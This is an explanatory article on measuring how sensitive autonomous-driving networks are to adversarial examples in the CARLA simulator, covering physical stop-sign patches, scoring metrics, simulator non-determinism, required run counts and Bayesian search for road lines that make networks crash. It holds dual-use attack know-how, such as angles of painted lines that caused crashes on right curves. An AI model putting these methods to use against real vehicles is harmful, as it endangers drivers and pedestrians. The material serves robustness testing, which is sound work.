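# Using driving simulators to measure how sensitive a driving network is to adversarial examples

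## Adversarial examples, driving networks and simulators

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to optical illusions for machines. A driving network is a neural network that turns sensor data into detections, a planned path or control commands, and adversarial examples can cause it to make mistakes in traffic. A driving simulator is a program that models a road, its traffic and the car's sensors. A tester can use one to put an altered object into a scene, show it to the network from many distances and angles, and record what follows. The tester does this to measure sensitivity, which is how much the network's output, or the car's driving, worsens under a stated set of alterations.

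The textbook definition concerns images. In the notation of a review by Yan and Yin (2025), *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, $x_0$ is the original input, $y_0$ its correct label and $f$ the network. An adversarial example is then

$$\tilde{x} = x_0 + \Delta, \quad \|\Delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad f(\tilde{x}) \neq y_0.$$

The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Yan and Yin list attacks of this kind on sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and the processing of LiDAR (laser range) data.

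The budget is less essential than the formula implies. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) built stop signs with alterations they called overt. A person would notice the odd colours but still recognise a stop sign, while an off-the-shelf detector labelled the sign as something else.

### Altering the frame and altering the object

Adding $\Delta$ to a camera frame requires access to the frame after the camera has taken it. An attacker with that access can change every pixel, including the sky, and compute a new change for each frame. An attacker who can only put stickers on roadside objects can do neither. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe the constraints on altering a real object. The alteration can cover only the object, because the background shifts as the car moves. It must be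 strong enough for the camera to resolve and use colours that a printer can reproduce. One fixed pattern also has to work across all the distances, angles and lighting conditions of an approach. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) explores an in-between case, in which a dotted sticker on the camera itself alters the images without anyone touching the object.

A simulator allows both kinds of alteration. The tester can add numbers to the finished image, or put a pattern on the stop sign in the simulator's model of the scene, from which the simulator computes, or renders, the camera image. The second method makes a simulator worth using, because rendering determines how large, slanted and brightly lit the pattern appears in each frame. A pattern printed or painted on a surface and optimised to mislead a network is called a patch.

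### What the tester puts under test

The smallest unit is a perception network, which turns images into descriptions of the scene, such as where the signs, cars and lane edges are. It may be a classifier, which outputs one label for an image, or a detector, which proposes boxes around the relevant objects in a whole street scene and labels each box. If a detector misses a stop sign, the tester still does not know whether the car would have stopped.

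An end-to-end network maps images directly to a path or to steering. It may have no "stop sign" output to check, so the tester has to look for the error in the path. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes driving systems as moving from separate modules towards end-to-end designs, including vision-language-action models, which process images and language in one network that outputs driving actions.

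A driving agent is the whole program that drives the car. Besides one or more networks, it may have trackers, which keep an object in memory through frames where the detector loses it. It may also have rules, and controllers that turn a planned path into throttle, brake and steering. Any of these parts can reduce the effect of a network's error or make it worse. Wong, Li and Fung (2025) observe in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* that many papers have presented attacks that mislead individual models, but that it remains unclear whether such attacks produce harmful driving. They therefore attack complete agents, without changing the agents' code.

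### One cycle of the simulation

CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, is the usual tool in this field. *Foundations*, an introductory page of its documentation, describes a server that runs the simulated world and client programs that send it instructions. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents, uses this setup, and *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* defines how an agent connects to it.

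1. The server holds the scene state: the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, the traffic lights, the sun and the weather.
2. From that state it computes the sensor data. A Leaderboard agent may carry up to eight cameras, two LiDARs and four radars, besides positioning and speed sensors. If there is a patch in view, this is where it enters the pixels.
3. The evaluation program calls the agent's `run_step` function, once per time step, and hands over the sensor data with a timestamp.
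4. The agent's networks compute their outputs, and the rest of the agent turns these into a control command.
5. The server applies the command to its physical model of the car and advances the clock by a fixed amount. CARLA's own example uses 0.05 seconds, or twenty steps per simulated second.
6. The car and everything else have moved a little. That is the new scene state, and the next image shows the patch from a slightly different place.

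In CARLA's default asynchronous mode, the server runs as fast as it can, and a slow client may lose or mix up sensor data, so the test would partly measure the speed of the computer. In synchronous mode, the server waits for the client before each step, but this removes the penalty that a slow network would face on a road.

In a closed-loop test, all six steps of the cycle run, and the network's output changes what it receives next. A small steering error early on may take the car closer to the patch or out of view of it. In an open-loop test, the images are fixed in advance and the network's output is only saved to a results file. CARLA's recorder can be used this way because it saves a drive and replays it exactly, moving each vehicle as recorded regardless of the output of the network under test. Open-loop tests require few resources and allow a frame-by-frame comparison with and without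 the patch, but they cannot show whether the car would recover from an error.

Testers also differ in how much access they have to the network. A white-box search for a damaging pattern uses the network's internal weights, typically to compute which change to each pixel would raise the error most. A black-box search only submits inputs and reads outputs. Yan and Yin note that these outputs may be a full set of confidence scores or just the final answer. Testers can also optimise a pattern on one network and try it on another. Eykholt and colleagues defend white-box testing by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's network, and that a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker available.

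These adversarial examples all change what the sensors pick up. Simulators are also used for another kind of adversarial testing, in which another car cuts in or a pedestrian steps out at the worst moment. The car can crash in such a scene even if the network perceives it perfectly, so those tests don't isolate sensitivity to adversarial examples. Here the other road users follow the same script with and without the patch.

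### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

By 2017 researchers had shown that adversarial images could still work after being printed and re-photographed, at least in single photographs taken from close by. In July of that year Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such images were less of a threat to a moving car, whose camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. They reasoned that a pattern that works at one distance tends to fail at the next, so a majority vote over recent frames would outweigh the few misread ones.

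Their main experiment used stop signs printed on A4 paper and YOLO, a widely used detector. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative gradient method. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%. The pattern had almost no effect at that distance, but YOLO already missed most of the unaltered signs, which left the pattern little to disrupt. Coarser patterns, which the team had optimised against a sign classifier, sometimes had more effect at the greater distance. With one method, altered signs were recognised at 70% of the rate for clean signs at half a metre, but only 23% at 1.5 metres. The team took this to mean that each pattern has a distance at which it works best. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. Errors were rare, though in one case YOLO labelled the sign a sports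 ball for two frames.

Other researchers objected at once. Ian Goodfellow of Google told Quartz, for *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, that the patterns did clearly interfere with the detector. Within five days, OpenAI had a counterexample in *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). Athalye first confirmed that an ordinary adversarial image is fragile. A classifier labelled an altered image of a cat as a desktop computer, but labelled it a cat again after a zoom of 1.002. He then optimised the image over many random scalings, rotations and shifts at once, and the result still fooled the classifier under newly sampled transformations. This is the idea behind expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many sampled views. The result refuted the claim that a change of view defeats every pattern, but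 it was shown on a classifier, whereas a car needs a detector.

Eykholt and colleagues tested an attack in conditions closer to real driving. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it with a smartphone mounted on a car, which approached from about 250 feet away at no more than 20 miles per hour. Their classifier output "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, while it classified a clean sign correctly every time. The weakness of the test is that someone cropped each frame to the sign by hand before the classifier processed it.

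Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) challenged that step in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. A tight crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and slant before the classifier gets the image. A detector has to place its own box, and it does so imprecisely, so the pattern's position in the box varies. The sticker team later tried looser, partly random crops on the same classifier. The stickers still produced the chosen wrong label in 70% of cases on average and some wrong label in 90%, so imprecise boxes alone do not explain why the detectors still recognized the signs.

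By December, three of the sceptics had made the kind of adversarial example they had doubted. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used frames from a dozen videos to optimise stop signs against Faster R-CNN. All three of their patterns fooled the detector when pasted digitally into other videos. When the patterns were printed and filmed from a passing car, two fooled it only occasionally. The third, by far the most extreme, fooled it more often, though the team said poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. *ShapeShifter* and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* followed in 2018. The latter extended the sticker method to make a detector ignore the sign.

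The sceptics were wrong to doubt that such objects can exist, but they were right that a result for a classifier does not carry over to a detector. Nobody had established how often a given pattern works over a car's whole approach, or how the car would respond. In all of these drives, a person drove and the network's output did not control the car. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that an attacker can cover a stop sign with a bag or knock it down with far less effort, and that wind can knock signs down too, so a self-driving car has to cope safely with missing signs anyway. This is hard to refute as an argument about what attackers will do, and it gives testers a reason to measure the driving as well as the detection.

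### The move into CARLA

Measuring a network's driving on real roads is expensive, and it can be dangerous, for example when the network has to drive a car through a junction where it may miss the stop sign. Lux, Bixler and Shea-Blymyer (2017), in *Adversarial Control of Neural Network Policies*, gave time, space, resources and the need for a legal framework as reasons to use a simulated self-driving car.

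Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) argued for using CARLA in particular in *Towards the Realistic Evaluation of Evasion Attacks using CARLA*, a short talk proposal from Intel and Georgia Tech. The team, some of whom had made the *ShapeShifter* signs, knew the routine of computing a pattern, printing it, testing it outdoors and starting again. They expected that CARLA would shorten this process and that its repeatable scenes would let them test one pattern under many conditions.

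Their example was a T-shirt they had printed with a pattern that made a detector label the wearer a bird. When they copied the pattern onto a CARLA pedestrian, it still worked, but only from a limited set of camera positions. They then made a new pattern inside CARLA that covered the whole shirt, and it worked from various positions and from further away. They also tried a defence using CARLA's depth channel, which records distance but not colour. An ordinary detector could pick out a stop sign from this channel alone, so an attacker would have to change the sign's shape as well as its paint.

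This evidence is thin because it consists of single frames with confidence values, with no failure rates and no car driving itself. The team also didn't report printing the shirt they had made in CARLA, which would have been the obvious check. Still, the example raises the two questions that anyone making such a measurement has to answer: how sensitive the network is, to which alterations and from which views, and whether the simulated result holds on a road with real ink, light and a real camera.

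## How sensitivity is scored

A sensitivity score depends on what the tester counts as a failure and which alterations they allow. A failure may be a missed stop sign or a steering error above some limit for a network on its own, or a collision for a complete driving agent. The same patch can cause many missed signs and no collisions, so a score is hard to interpret without its definition.

### Scoring the network's output

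The most direct measure is the size of the smallest alteration that causes a failure. In the notation of the textbook definition, for an image $x_0$,

$$\epsilon^*(x_0) = \min\{\|\Delta\|_p : f(x_0+\Delta) \neq y_0\}.$$

A small $\epsilon^*$ means the network is sensitive around that image. The value differs from image to image, so the tester needs a median or distribution over many images. The measure suits faint changes spread over the whole frame. A patch can change the pixels it covers as much as the printer allows, so for patches the tester would look for the smallest area that works.

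The tester can also fix the size of the alteration and measure the damage. If $A(\epsilon)$ is the network's accuracy on images altered by at most $\epsilon$, the loss is $A(0) - A(\epsilon)$. For a detector, $A$ might be the share of signs it finds. For a network that outputs a steering angle $s$, the counterpart is the mean change over $T$ frames:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |s(x_t+\Delta_t) - s(x_t)|.$$

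*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used two limits, 4 and 8, on how much any pixel value could change in one of its attacks. Testing more than one limit is useful because a network that performs better than another at 4 may perform worse at 8.

The mean size of the steering change does not show the direction of the errors. Steering two degrees too far left and then two degrees too far right gives the same mean as staying two degrees off to one side. The left and right errors largely cancel out, but if the front wheels of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase stay two degrees off, the car is about 2.6 metres off its line after 20 metres.

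Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the specified failure occurs. If $S_i$ is 1 when trial $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ trials

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i.$$

A trial can be a frame or a whole run, and an attack's success rate per frame can differ widely from its rate per run. The 84.8% that Eykholt and colleagues reported for their stickers was a rate per frame. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign for 100 frames, or five seconds at CARLA's twenty steps per second, and the detector misses the sign in 20 of them, a per-frame rate of 20%. If the misses are scattered, a tracker can probably fill them in and the car stops, but the car may not stop if they all come in the second when it has to start braking.

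A success rate also counts failures that would have happened anyway. Attack gain subtracts them:

$$G = r_{\text{patch}} - r_{\text{clean}},$$

where $r$ is the failure rate under otherwise identical conditions. For the printed stop signs of Lu and colleagues, the success rate rose slightly with distance, from 71% at half a metre to 73% at 1.5 metres, while the gain fell from 36 percentage points to one. A low gain may mean a robust network or, as in that case, one that was failing already. Publishing both rates settles which it is.

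### Scoring a patch over many views

A single rate averages over distances and angles, and a patch may work only in some of them. The operational envelope keeps the views apart. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, define it as

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\},$$

where $\theta$ is one viewing condition (the camera's position relative to the object, its orientation and its lens settings), $\Theta$ is the set of conditions under study, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds there. In practice the tester samples conditions, sorts them into bins and reports the success rate in each bin.

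Reducing the envelope to one percentage brings back the averaging problem. If the tester samples all angles equally, many views will be ones no car on the road would have. The envelope's position matters as well as its size. A patch that hides a stop sign only beyond 40 metres leaves a car at 50 km/h enough room to brake. A smaller envelope around the point where braking must begin could be more dangerous, but the tester has to let the agent drive to find out.

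### Scoring the drive

Lane deviation is the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Sahu and colleagues compute it at each time step as

$$L_{\text{dev}} = |(\mathbf{l}_{\text{ego}} - \mathbf{l}_{\text{wp}}) \cdot \hat{\mathbf{n}}|,$$

where $\mathbf{l}_{\text{ego}}$ is the car's position, $\mathbf{l}_{\text{wp}}$ is a reference point on the lane's centre line and $\hat{\mathbf{n}}$ is a unit vector pointing across the lane. It registers a gradual drift long before the car hits anything. However, a car that runs a stop sign in the middle of its lane has a deviation of zero, and one that correctly steers around a parked van has a large one. A mean over the route can also hide one short, dangerous swerve, so the maximum belongs beside it.

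The driving score combines progress and rule-breaking. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, it is $R \times P$. Route completion $R$ is the percentage of the route's distance that the agent covered. The infraction penalty $P$ starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient:

$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The coefficient is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for a stop sign. Suppose an agent covers 80% of a route, hits one pedestrian and runs one red light. Then $P = 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.35$ and the driving score is $80 \times 0.35 = 28$. A car that stopped for good after 28% of the route, without any infraction, would also score 28.

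CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept the multiplication and added infractions such as failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. The rule changed with version 2.1 in March 2025. CARLA explained that participants had learned to end a run early, because driving on risked losing more through penalties than it gained in distance. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

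$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

with new coefficients, including 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.40 for a red light. The run that scored 28 now scores $80 / 2.4 \approx 33.3$. A comparison of an old score with a new one could therefore show an "improvement" of five points with no change in the driving, and CARLA advises against comparing 2.0 scores with 2.1 scores.

The difference matters for adversarial tests. Take an agent that hits another vehicle once in every fifth of the route:

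| Route completed | Collisions | Score under 1.0 and 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

Under the old rule, a patch that made this agent freeze after 40% of the route would almost double its score, from 7.8 to 14.4, and so appear to improve its driving. Under the new rule, the score correctly falls from 22.2 to 16.7. Most published scores for agents under attack are hard to interpret without the route completion and infraction counts, which the Leaderboard software already writes to its results file. The overall score is the mean over routes, so a patch that appears on one of twenty routes can lower it by at most five points.

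### What a search can prove

The tester cannot measure $\epsilon^*$ directly, so they search for an alteration that makes the network fail. If they find one of size 6, then $\epsilon^*$ is at most 6. This is an upper bound on the network's robustness, and a better search may lower it. If they find nothing up to size 6, $\epsilon^*$ may still be 6 or less, because the search may have missed a damaging alteration. Similarly, the worst patch found so far may be much weaker than the worst patch possible. Two networks are therefore comparable only if the tester searched equally hard against both, and a network can appear robust just because it is hard to search.

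Formal verification gives a lower bound on $\epsilon^*$. The verifier turns the network into a system of mathematical constraints, then adds the constraints that the input lies in a stated region and that the output is unsafe. If a solver proves that no input satisfies all of them, then no failure exists in that region, whatever attack is used. A proof covering perturbations up to size 2 and a counterexample at size 6 would place $\epsilon^*$ between 2 and 6.

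In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues tried a solver called Marabou on a network that parks a car in CARLA. The network takes in 61 LiDAR distances and some vehicle signals, stacked over five time steps, so it is tiny compared with a camera network. For one moment from each of three successful parking runs, the team defined two dangerous outputs, such as strong acceleration with a sharp left turn, and Marabou ruled out all six.

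That result is narrower than a robustness proof because it covers only three recorded inputs, and running the network once on each would give the same answer. The team then added random noise to the LiDAR signal and repeated the check 1,000 times per test. In one of these tests, the dangerous left turn became possible in 11% of cases. At high noise levels, the agent often stood still. These checks also covered only sampled points, and the team left verification over ranges of inputs to future work. Even a proof over a range of inputs would cover only a single decision, and this network makes five per second. For a patch on a road sign, the set of inputs to verify would have to include every image the camera could take of every permitted pattern, which is much harder to specify than a range for each LiDAR distance.

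### The control conditions

Measuring an attack's gain requires at least a baseline run of the unaltered scene, with the same starting position, weather and traffic. This comparison does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the object that carries it, because any rectangle stuck over the word STOP hides part of what the detector uses, whatever is printed on it.

The remedy is a third condition with a plain or random patch of the same size in the same place. The gain then splits into two parts:

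$$r_{\text{patch}} - r_{\text{clean}} = (r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{clean}}) + (r_{\text{patch}} - r_{\text{plain}}).$$

Suppose a detector misses a clean sign in 5% of frames, the sign with a grey rectangle in 20%, and the sign with the optimised patch in 60%. Covering part of the sign accounts for 15 percentage points of the increase, and the optimised pattern accounts for the other 40. If the grey rectangle alone had produced 55%, the network would have a problem with dirt and stickers, and the optimisation would have added only 5 points. A grey patch has no texture, so testers also need random patches to find out whether any busy pattern would have the same effect. Several are better than one, because a single random pattern may be unusually harmful or harmless.

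### Same settings, different outcomes

All of these comparisons assume that a scene without the patch would unfold the same way if run twice. Simulators built on game engines do not guarantee this. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, whose designers wanted smooth real-time graphics and did not need exact repeatability.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) describes the main causes of variation between runs. A game engine may adjust its physics time step to the speed of the computer. It also spreads work over several processor cores and the graphics card, and the order in which tasks finish can change from run to run. Rounding errors are repeatable, but the sum of three rounded numbers can depend on the order of addition, so a change in timing can slightly change a car's position.

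The team then measured the effect in CARLA, in synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. They ran each of six T-junction scenes 1,000 times, with cars and pedestrians that followed preset paths, and computed how far each one's position spread around its mean. They accepted a spread of up to 1 cm. The spread was far below a nanometre with pedestrians alone. It reached 3 cm with two cars that did not collide, 31 cm with two that did, and 59 cm with a car that hit a pedestrian. It stayed under 1 cm in every scene when they kept the processor and graphics card at no more than 75% load and discarded everything after a collision. A tester who optimises patches on the graphics card that also runs the simulator could easily exceed that load.

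Rare deviations are harder to detect. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, while three strayed by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who made 100 runs would see no deviation that large about 74% of the time.

Those scenes involved no neural network. When one is driving, a difference of a few centimetres can change its decision. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran an end-to-end agent, TransFuser++, ten times through each of 128 CARLA scenes. The number of infractions differed between runs in 40 scenes (31.3%). At one four-way junction, the agent passed safely in some runs, but in others it hit a red car, got stuck in front of it, or got stuck and then pushed through, causing several collisions. The team attributes the differences to the simulator because the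 agent's weights were frozen and its randomness was controlled.

In their most variable scene, the variation came instead from how CARLA counted collisions. A software bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA counted anywhere from zero to five collisions. Under the Leaderboard 1.0 rule, five collisions with a static object multiply the score by 0.12, so the same drive could keep its full score or lose almost nine tenths of it. Sahu and colleagues ran their attack experiment on a single route in the same CARLA version, 0.9.10.1.

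Over the 40 variable scenes, the count of collisions with vehicles had a mean standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.03 for red-light violations and zero for collisions with pedestrians. MetaDrive, a lighter simulator with simpler scenes, gave identical results across repeated runs in all 200 scenes the team tried. Testers can therefore avoid the instability, at least when they don't need CARLA's detail.

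Software testers call a test flaky if it passes in some reruns and fails in others. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found flaky rates between 1% and 74% across five combinations of simulator and driving system, depending also on which requirement they checked. Rates were lower in CARLA than in BeamNG, the other simulator, and lower for a modular agent than for an end-to-end one. The driving software can also add variation. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) attributes irreproducible failures mainly to Apollo, Baidu's driving system. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists fluctuations in a neural controller's computing time among the causes of flaky tests for a mobile robot.

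One response is to discard the unstable scenes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did this with the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. This is risky when measuring sensitivity, because a scene whose outcome varies between runs even without a patch is probably one where a small disturbance has the most effect. Removing such scenes may make the agent look less sensitive than it is.

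A simulator can also be repeatable without being realistic, since it can give the same wrong result on every run. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that non-determinism makes the reality gap harder to measure but is not itself the gap. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that studies that repeated tests in a second simulator mostly failed to reproduce the failures from the first.

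### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent drives past a patch ten times and never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result still allows at the usual one-sided 95% level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

An agent that fails in a quarter of its runs could still complete ten runs without failing. Thirty runs without a failure lower the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to 9.5%, and 59 lower it to just under 5%. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

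Comparing failure rates takes more runs than people might expect. Suppose the agent fails in three of ten runs with the patch and in none of ten without it. If the patch made no difference, all three failures would fall in the patched group about 10.5% of the time, so a difference of 30 percentage points is weak evidence at this sample size. With four failures against none, that chance drops to 4.3%.

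Searching for a patch makes this worse. If an agent fails in 5% of runs without any patch, and the tester tries 100 harmless patches once each, about five will appear to work. When Amini and colleagues reran each test and kept its worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. Keeping the worst result is reasonable when the aim is to discover possible failures. To measure a failure rate, the tester has to test the chosen patch again, along with the controls, in runs that weren't used to choose it.

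Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment with at least 30 scenes and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. The 100 frames of one approach are nearly identical, so they are closer to one observation than to 100. In a fully deterministic simulator, ten runs with the same settings are identical, so they count as one run and the 26% bound does not apply. The tester then has to vary the starting position, the light or the traffic between runs, and the resulting failure rate applies to that mix of conditions.

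## Searching by repeated simulation runs

These run counts apply to a patch that the tester already has. Finding a damaging one takes more runs, and an ordinary simulator gives little guidance on where to look. A white-box search can adjust each pixel directly, but a tester who wants to paint a line on a road can change the pixels only by changing the paint. The game engine renders the image without providing gradients, which would show how each pixel changes when the line moves slightly. In a closed-loop test, the gradients would also have to pass through the car's physics and every later frame. Even with full access to the network's weights, the tester therefore has to treat the whole setup as a black box by running a scene, scoring the outcome, and using the score to choose the next scene.

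### A scene as a short list of numbers

The tester must first describe the possible alterations with a few parameters. These may be the position, angle, width and colour of a painted line, the height and pitch of a camera, the direction and elevation of the sun, or the position of an object on the road. The simulator builds a scene from each set of values, and running the driving network in that scene produces a score.

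The search can find only what this description includes. If it includes only black lines, even a perfect search won't show whether white lines are worse.

The simplest method is a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per parameter. With ten values per parameter and 30 seconds per run, a search over two parameters takes 50 minutes, four take three and a half days, and eight take about 95 years. A random search lets the tester stop at any time, but it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

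### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses all the earlier results to choose the next run, which is worthwhile when runs are slow. Let $\delta$ be the list of parameters and $f(\delta)$ the score, where a higher score means more damage. The tester first runs the simulator at several random values of $\delta$, then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts a score $\mu(\delta)$ for every untried $\delta$, with a standard deviation $\sigma(\delta)$ that measures how uncertain the prediction is.

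The predictions rely on similar scenes having similar scores. A function called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades. A common choice, known as Matérn 5/2, gives the scores of two scenes the correlation

$$k(s) = \left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,s + \tfrac{5}{3}s^2\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,s}.$$

Here $s$ is the distance between the two parameter lists, in multiples of a length scale that the tester fits to the data. The correlation is 0.52 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three. The predicted score is therefore close to an earlier run's score, with little uncertainty, when the parameters are close to that run's. As the parameters move away from those of all earlier runs, the prediction approaches a default value and the uncertainty grows.

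An acquisition rule then picks the next run. One such rule, expected improvement, computes how much a run would raise the best score so far, $y_{\max}$, on average:

$$u(\delta) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, f(\delta) - y_{\max})] = (\mu - y_{\max})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \quad z = \frac{\mu - y_{\max}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score is 10. A line similar to the best one has a predicted score of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.40. A line in an unexplored area has a predicted score of 8 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives an expected improvement of 0.79. The rule picks the unexplored line because it has a better chance of a much higher score. Computing $u$ is fast, so the computer can compare thousands of candidates before it simulates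 one.

The tester runs the chosen scene, adds the result to the data, refits the Gaussian process and repeats. They stop when the budget runs out or when the expected improvement is negligible everywhere. Even in the second case, a worse scene may exist, because a narrow band of harmful scenes may lie between the ones already tried. The simulator's own variation can also mislead the search by giving a harmless scene a high score in a single run. Adding a noise term to the Gaussian process and repeating the highest-scoring runs both help.

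### Black lines on CARLA's roads

A team led from Washington University in St. Louis used this method to find black lines that make an end-to-end network drive badly. The lines resemble skid marks, and the team expected them to confuse few human drivers. They tested the two networks that came with CARLA 0.8.2, both of which turn camera images into steering, throttle and brake. One learned by imitating human driving and also receives the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The other learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Most of the experiments use the imitation network because it drove better in unfamiliar settings.

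The team modified CARLA to lay a 200-by-200-pixel canvas over part of the road and draw any image on it. Each run lasted 60 to 100 frames and took 20 to 40 seconds to simulate. The main scenarios were a straight road and lanes that curve 90 degrees to the left or right.

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) began by sweeping over the position and angle of a single line or a pair of parallel lines, and over the gap between the paired lines. Pairs caused more severe infractions than single lines, and the imitation network withstood the lines better than the other network. The car was far more likely to leave the road or hit something on right curves than on straight roads or left curves.

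For right curves, the team examined 375 versions of the double line. The most damaging had angles between 90 and 115 degrees, while the size of the gap mattered less. Black lines at other angles serve as a control. They did less damage, so black paint alone does not explain the crashes.

To see why these lines worked, the team traced the strongest activations in a middle layer of the network back to the pixels that produced them. In a right curve without added lines, those pixels lay mainly along the road's double yellow line, and the network steered right (+0.58). With the black lines, the pixels lay along the added paint, and the network steered left (−0.18). In a normal left curve, the pixels lay along the curb, and the network also steered left (−0.24). The team concluded that the network probably mistakes the lines for a curb, which is plausible but based on the similarity between single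 images.

### The choice of score decides what the search finds

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking vision-based perception in end-to-end autonomous driving models*, then let the two lines take different angles, giving four parameters. A grid at the earlier resolution would need 12,960 runs. At 20 to 40 seconds each, these would take three to six days on one simulator, though the team estimated around 45 days. They instead used Bayesian optimisation, with 400 random runs followed by 600 selected using the acquisition rule. In all three scenarios, it found more successful lines than a random or grid search with the same number of runs.

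The search needs a score that rises gradually. If it only recorded whether the car crashed, and one line in a hundred caused a crash, the first hundred random runs would find no crash at all about 37% of the time. All the scores would then be equal and give no hint about where to look next. The team therefore compared three substitutes:

$$f_1 = \sum_t \theta_t, \qquad f_2 = \|p - p^0\|_2, \qquad f_3 = \sum_t |\theta_t - \theta_t^0|.$$

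Here $\theta_t$ is the steering output in frame $t$ and $p$ is the list of the car's positions, while $\theta_t^0$ and $p^0$ are the same quantities from a run without lines. The search can maximise the steering sum $f_1$ to aim for a crash to the right, or minimise it to aim for one to the left. The path deviation $f_2$ and the steering difference $f_3$ do not depend on direction.

The table gives the share of the 600 guided runs in which the car committed any infraction, with collisions in brackets.

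| Score | Left curve | Straight road | Right curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 81.8% (0%) | 1.0% (0%) | 27.8% (9.5%) |
| Path deviation | 35.4% (0%) | 76.2% (2.5%) | 42.8% (24.0%) |
| Steering difference | 99.8% (0%) | 77.3% (7.5%) | 100% (95.2%) |

Right curves were again the worst case, with the car crashing in 95.2% of the guided runs that used the steering difference as the score. On left curves, it entered the opposite lane in almost every run but never crashed, so a "success" there is much less severe.

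On the straight road, a tester who used only the steering sum would have seen infractions in 1% of runs and could have concluded that the network was robust. With the steering difference, the same network committed infractions in 77.3% of runs on that road. The steering sum failed because the network often steers back after a swerve, and the two movements partly cancel in the sum. The network had learned to correct itself this way because its training included runs with a randomly shifted starting position. On left curves, some lines also changed the throttle, which the steering sum doesn't measure.

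These percentages describe the search, not how often an arbitrary painted line causes a failure. Once the acquisition rule has found a harmful angle, it tends to propose similar lines, and the percentages in the table include all of them. Estimating the failure rate for an arbitrary line would require testing randomly chosen lines.

### Hijacking the route

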